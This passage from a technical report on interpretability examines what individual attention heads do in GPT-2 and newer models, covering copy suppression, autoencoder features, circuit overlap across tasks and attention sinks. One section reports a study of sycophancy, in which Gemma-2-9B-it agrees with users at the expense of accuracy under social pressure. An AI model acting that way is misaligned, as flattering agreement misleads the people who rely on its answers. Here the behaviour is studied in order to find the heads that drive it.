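They then ablated the head on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of positions where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, the model was already predicting a token that had appeared earlier in the text, and the head attended strongly to that token and lowered its logit.

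To cover the rest of the text, they designed an ablation that removes everything except copy suppression. Of the contributions that make up the head's output, they kept those from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the others with averages. Within each remaining contribution, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. The share of the head's effect that this explains is

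$$1-\frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the divergence when an average replaces the head's whole direct effect. If these were 0.002 and 0.010, copy suppression would explain 80%. The actual figure was 76.9%, but other ways of measuring it give quite different answers:

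| Measure | Share explained |
|---|---:|
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average size of the change in loss, ignoring its sign | 45% |
| KL divergence, with attention recomputed from the prediction of each token alone | 25% |
| The same, also using related words and a fitted adjustment for each token | 61% |

Increases and decreases in loss can cancel out in the 82% figure but not in the 45% figure. The last two rows come from a stricter test of the QK side, which has to reproduce the head's attention weights from the model's predictions. The main test keeps the actual weights and only restricts which tokens count. McDougall and colleagues took the shortfall as a sign that the head has other important functions. But in 39 of the 57 worst failures, the head had attended most to a capitalised word, and they suspect their method failed to recognise copy suppression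 of names.

Many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% under these restrictions, though none scored as high as head 10.7. Part of the 76.9% may therefore reflect how late heads work in general. There is good evidence that copy suppression is the head's main job on ordinary text, but weaker evidence that it is the only one. McDougall and colleagues don't explain how strongly the head suppresses a word in a given context.

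Even a head with one job can be hard to summarise with one importance score. Head 10.7 lowers the loss on average, but it harms the prediction at almost as many positions as it helps. For example, suppressing "love" is useful if the next word is "war" but harmful if the writer repeats "love". In a random sample of text, almost all heads in layers 9 to 11 had harmful direct effects on more than a quarter of tokens. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 were harmful on most tokens but beneficial on average.

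When McDougall and colleagues removed name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10 had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The two heads did their usual job on a changed input, so their response to the ablation doesn't need a separate label.

### A survey of all 144 heads

McDougall and colleagues chose a head that stood out. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* covers every head in GPT-2 small and gives a very different estimate of how common such heads are. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each of a model's internal vectors by combining a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Each feature ideally represents one recognisable thing, such as "this text is about pets" or "the next token is 'board', because it followed this word before".

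The researchers trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of all twelve heads laid end to end, before the output matrix mixes them. Each feature $d_i$ therefore consists of twelve slices, one for each head. They measured how much of feature $i$ belongs to head $k$ by the length of its slice:

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

For each head, one of them examined the ten features with the highest shares and judged whether they were related.

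| Top ten features | Heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---:|---:|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.5% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| More varied | 118 | 81.9% |

From this they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. They checked one head, 10.2, independently. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also predicts the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. The researchers built a set of prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks.

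The 90% estimate is less secure than the result for 10.2. It counts the eight heads with minor exceptions as having several functions, and the figure is 85% if they are counted as having one. The ten features are also the ones most exclusive to a head, not necessarily the ones it uses most often. A head could perform one function nearly all the time and still have a varied list.

The judgement also depends on how broadly one describes a function. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of a text and raise the logits of words related to it. The annotator counted the head as having several functions because the topics are unrelated, but the researchers say that "context head" would be a reasonable single label. By the annotator's stricter standard, copy suppression would also count as many functions, one for each word. Head 10.2 differs from these cases because no simple description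 covers both digits and web addresses.

### Components that every task uses

A researcher studying one task may not notice that a head matters just as much for others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, the naming task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science exam questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

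The model's heads and MLPs were scored with integrated gradients on each of 1,000 examples per task. The top 10% of components on an example formed that example's circuit, and the task's circuit contained every component that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The median was 88.6%, so the same components kept appearing. For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$. With six tasks, the specificity gap is

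$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\ne A}\Delta_A^B$$

In the study, removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. On average, removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 0.7 points more. This difference was 1.6 points when the components' outputs were replaced with averages instead of zeros.

To find out which components did the damage, Li and Subramani compared the circuits for each pair of tasks, using only components that had appeared in every example. They separated the components that the two circuits shared from those that belonged to only one. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing components found in only one task's circuit usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. But removing those found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the model's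 accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Heads shared between two circuits do not necessarily show that the tasks use the same algorithm. Earlier researchers found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's naming circuit also belong to its circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. But in Li and Subramani's study, the overlap extends to unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions, where the shared components may be necessary for the model to work at all. Huang's weak evidence for copying-specific heads fits this pattern.

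However, the study provides less evidence about heads than about whole circuits, because MLPs made up more than 93% of the circuits in both Gemma models. The base model has only 26 MLPs, and the top 10% of its components comes to about 24, so circuits made almost entirely of MLPs were almost certain to overlap. Removing most of a model's MLPs should also disrupt nearly any task. Heads made up half to three quarters of the circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, where the gap was also close to zero, but Li and Subramani didn't remove the heads separately from the MLPs.

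The results also depend on the scoring method. A second method, relevance patching, gave a larger average gap of 5.4 points, and about 13 in the Gemma models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). When integrated gradients produced both circuits, the overlap was 0.56 even for different tasks. Some components may therefore appear in every circuit because integrated gradients favours them.

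### Why an attention sink says little about a task

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLPs and three were heads. Li and Subramani recorded where the three heads attended from the last position, using 16 prompts per task:

| Head | Attention to the start token | Attention to the body of the prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4.10 | 76% | 10% |
| 9.21 | 42% | 39% |
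| 15.18 | 14% | 74% |

Head 4.10 is an attention sink, and the start token it attends to carries no information about the task. The formula for a head's output shows what this means, if $x_0$ is the vector at the start token:

$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i=A_{i0}\,W_OW_V\,x_0+\sum_{j\ge 1}A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j$$

The start token can attend only to itself, so $x_0$ is the same in every text. When $A_{i0}$ is large, the first term is close to a constant vector, whether the prompt is a sum or a sentence about Mary and John. If later components rely on that constant, zero ablation could hurt performance on every task. The head would then rank high for both addition and the naming task, although its output carries almost no information about either. Its score would be lower under mean ablation.

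This can't fully explain 4.10. Integrated gradients scores depend on how a head's output differs between the original and altered prompts, so any constant part of the output cancels out. Something else must have varied, such as the amount of attention on the start token or what the head copied from the other tokens. The scores also include earlier positions, where the head may not act as a sink. Because 4.10 is in an early layer, a small change in its output can affect all the layers after it.

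Li and Subramani didn't ablate the three heads individually, so it is unclear how much any of the tasks depends on head 4.10. Sok and colleagues' ablations showed that a head can be a sink without being important.

From the last position, head 15.18 put 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems, 47% on the true and false values in logic problems, and 47% on the names in the naming task. One could describe this as a single job, gathering the tokens the answer depends on. That description would fit all three tasks, but it wouldn't explain how the model adds two numbers or picks the right name.

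### A head that attention patterns missed

Ablation can also draw attention to a head whose behaviour looks ordinary. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. They wrote 948 situations involving social pressure and gave each to Gemma-2-9B-it with four instructions. Three described a personality that agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and the fourth was neutral.

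Jain and colleagues examined the 96 heads in six layers. Five of their measures described attention, including how spread out it was, how far back it reached, and how much went to the description of the personality. A sixth was the size of the head's output. Head 30.7 did not stand out on any of the six, but it had the highest score of any head on an ablation measure they call specificity. They conclude that attention measures and ablation provide different information.

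That conclusion is right, but the high score doesn't show that 30.7 is specific to sycophancy. Their measure is

$$\frac{\text{KL divergence after zero ablation}}{\text{KL divergence after mean ablation}}$$

The ratio for head 30.7 was between 13 and 23. A high ratio seems to mean that the model mainly needs a typical output from the head. With a ratio of 20, replacing the head's output with its average instead of zero prevents 95% of the damage. Jain and colleagues interpret a high ratio the opposite way, as a sign that the head carries information an average can't replace. Li and Janson would attribute most of the zero-ablation effect to spoofing.

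A second measure, closer to what this report calls specificity, divides the effect of removing a head under one personality by the average effect under the other two. Head 30.7 scored 2.34 for the warm personality, and at least four other heads scored higher, up to 3.68. Of the 96 heads, 26 scored above 1.5 for the warm personality, and none did for either of the other two. This may mean that these heads contribute to warm agreement, or that the model's predictions under the warm instruction are easier to disturb. Removing random directions from the same layers would help distinguish these explanations.

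Head 26.12 redistributed its attention more than any other head when the personality changed, but removing it barely affected the output. Someone choosing heads by how much their attention changed would have picked 26.12 and overlooked 30.7. Ablation suggests that 26.12 would have been the wrong choice, since it doesn't seem to drive the behaviour, at least by itself. Ablation also shows that the model depends on the output of 30.7, but not what that head does.

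### Units smaller than a head

If most heads do several things, a head may be the wrong unit to describe. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* uses features as an alternative unit, and with them resolves a question that analysis of whole heads had left open. Wang and colleagues had concluded that the position signal in the naming circuit probably represents the distance between the two mentions of "John".

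The researchers split the output of layer 5 into features and removed them one at a time. Three features had a notable effect on the logit difference, and all three responded to a repeated word that had earlier appeared next to "and". This suggested that the signal encodes whether "John" came before or after "and" in "Mary and John".

They tested this without the autoencoder by patching the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". In one test, the outputs came from sentences with different names, extra words at the start, and extra words between the two mentions of the repeated name. Only the order around "and" stayed the same, yet the model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured relative to zero ablation. When the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", the model kept just 43%. Ablating whole heads had already shown that the signal mattered, and splitting their output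 into features showed what the signal was.

Features can also reveal a function that no single head performs. In a two-layer model, the researchers found a feature for being inside a question that starts with "Which". Several heads contributed to it, so labeling each head separately would have missed their shared function. Other features correspond closely to one head. In the same model, a single induction head accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature for predicting "board" from an earlier occurrence.

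More recently, Li and Subramani tested whether smaller units make better circuits. They repeated their measurements on individual MLP neurons in all five models, and on autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. These features come from the residual stream, which combines the output of heads and MLPs, so the comparison is about unit size and doesn't directly test splitting heads.

| Circuit made of | Consistency | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
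|---|---:|---:|
| Heads and MLPs | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

In Gemma-2-2B, smaller units gave circuits that were much more specific to their tasks but varied greatly from one example to the next. The one clear advantage of features over neurons was that their circuits were about a tenth of the size.

The naming task shows why consistency can be so low. Removing the 256 features that most examples shared left the model's accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between sentences. A circuit made of features may therefore omit those that solve the task, because "Mary" and "Lisa" need different features. A name mover head copies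 either name, so it can appear in the circuit for both.

There are other good reasons to keep analysing heads. A head is part of the model's architecture, so a researcher can remove it exactly. An autoencoder only approximates the model, and its features depend on how it was trained. In GPT-2 small, the approximation was good enough to study the induction heads but not the S-inhibition heads or name movers, so the researchers couldn't trace the whole naming circuit through features. Their features also describe what heads write but not how the QK circuit determines where they attend. The amount of training is another obstacle, since Li and Subramani would have needed to train 108 more autoencoders to cover their other four models.

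Some researchers question whether a circuit should be specific to one task. Models may learn general operations and reuse them, which could help them handle new problems. On this view, a head that serves six tasks is worth understanding because it is reused, and it shouldn't be named after whichever task a researcher happened to study.

A head may apply one operation to many features. Olsson and colleagues, for example, proposed that a head matching similar vectors would handle both repetition and translation. Head 10.7 seems to work this way. In 42% of the cases McDougall and colleagues examined, the word it attended to was among the ten it suppressed most, but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed word was a variant of the attended word, such as "prison" when the text had "prisons".
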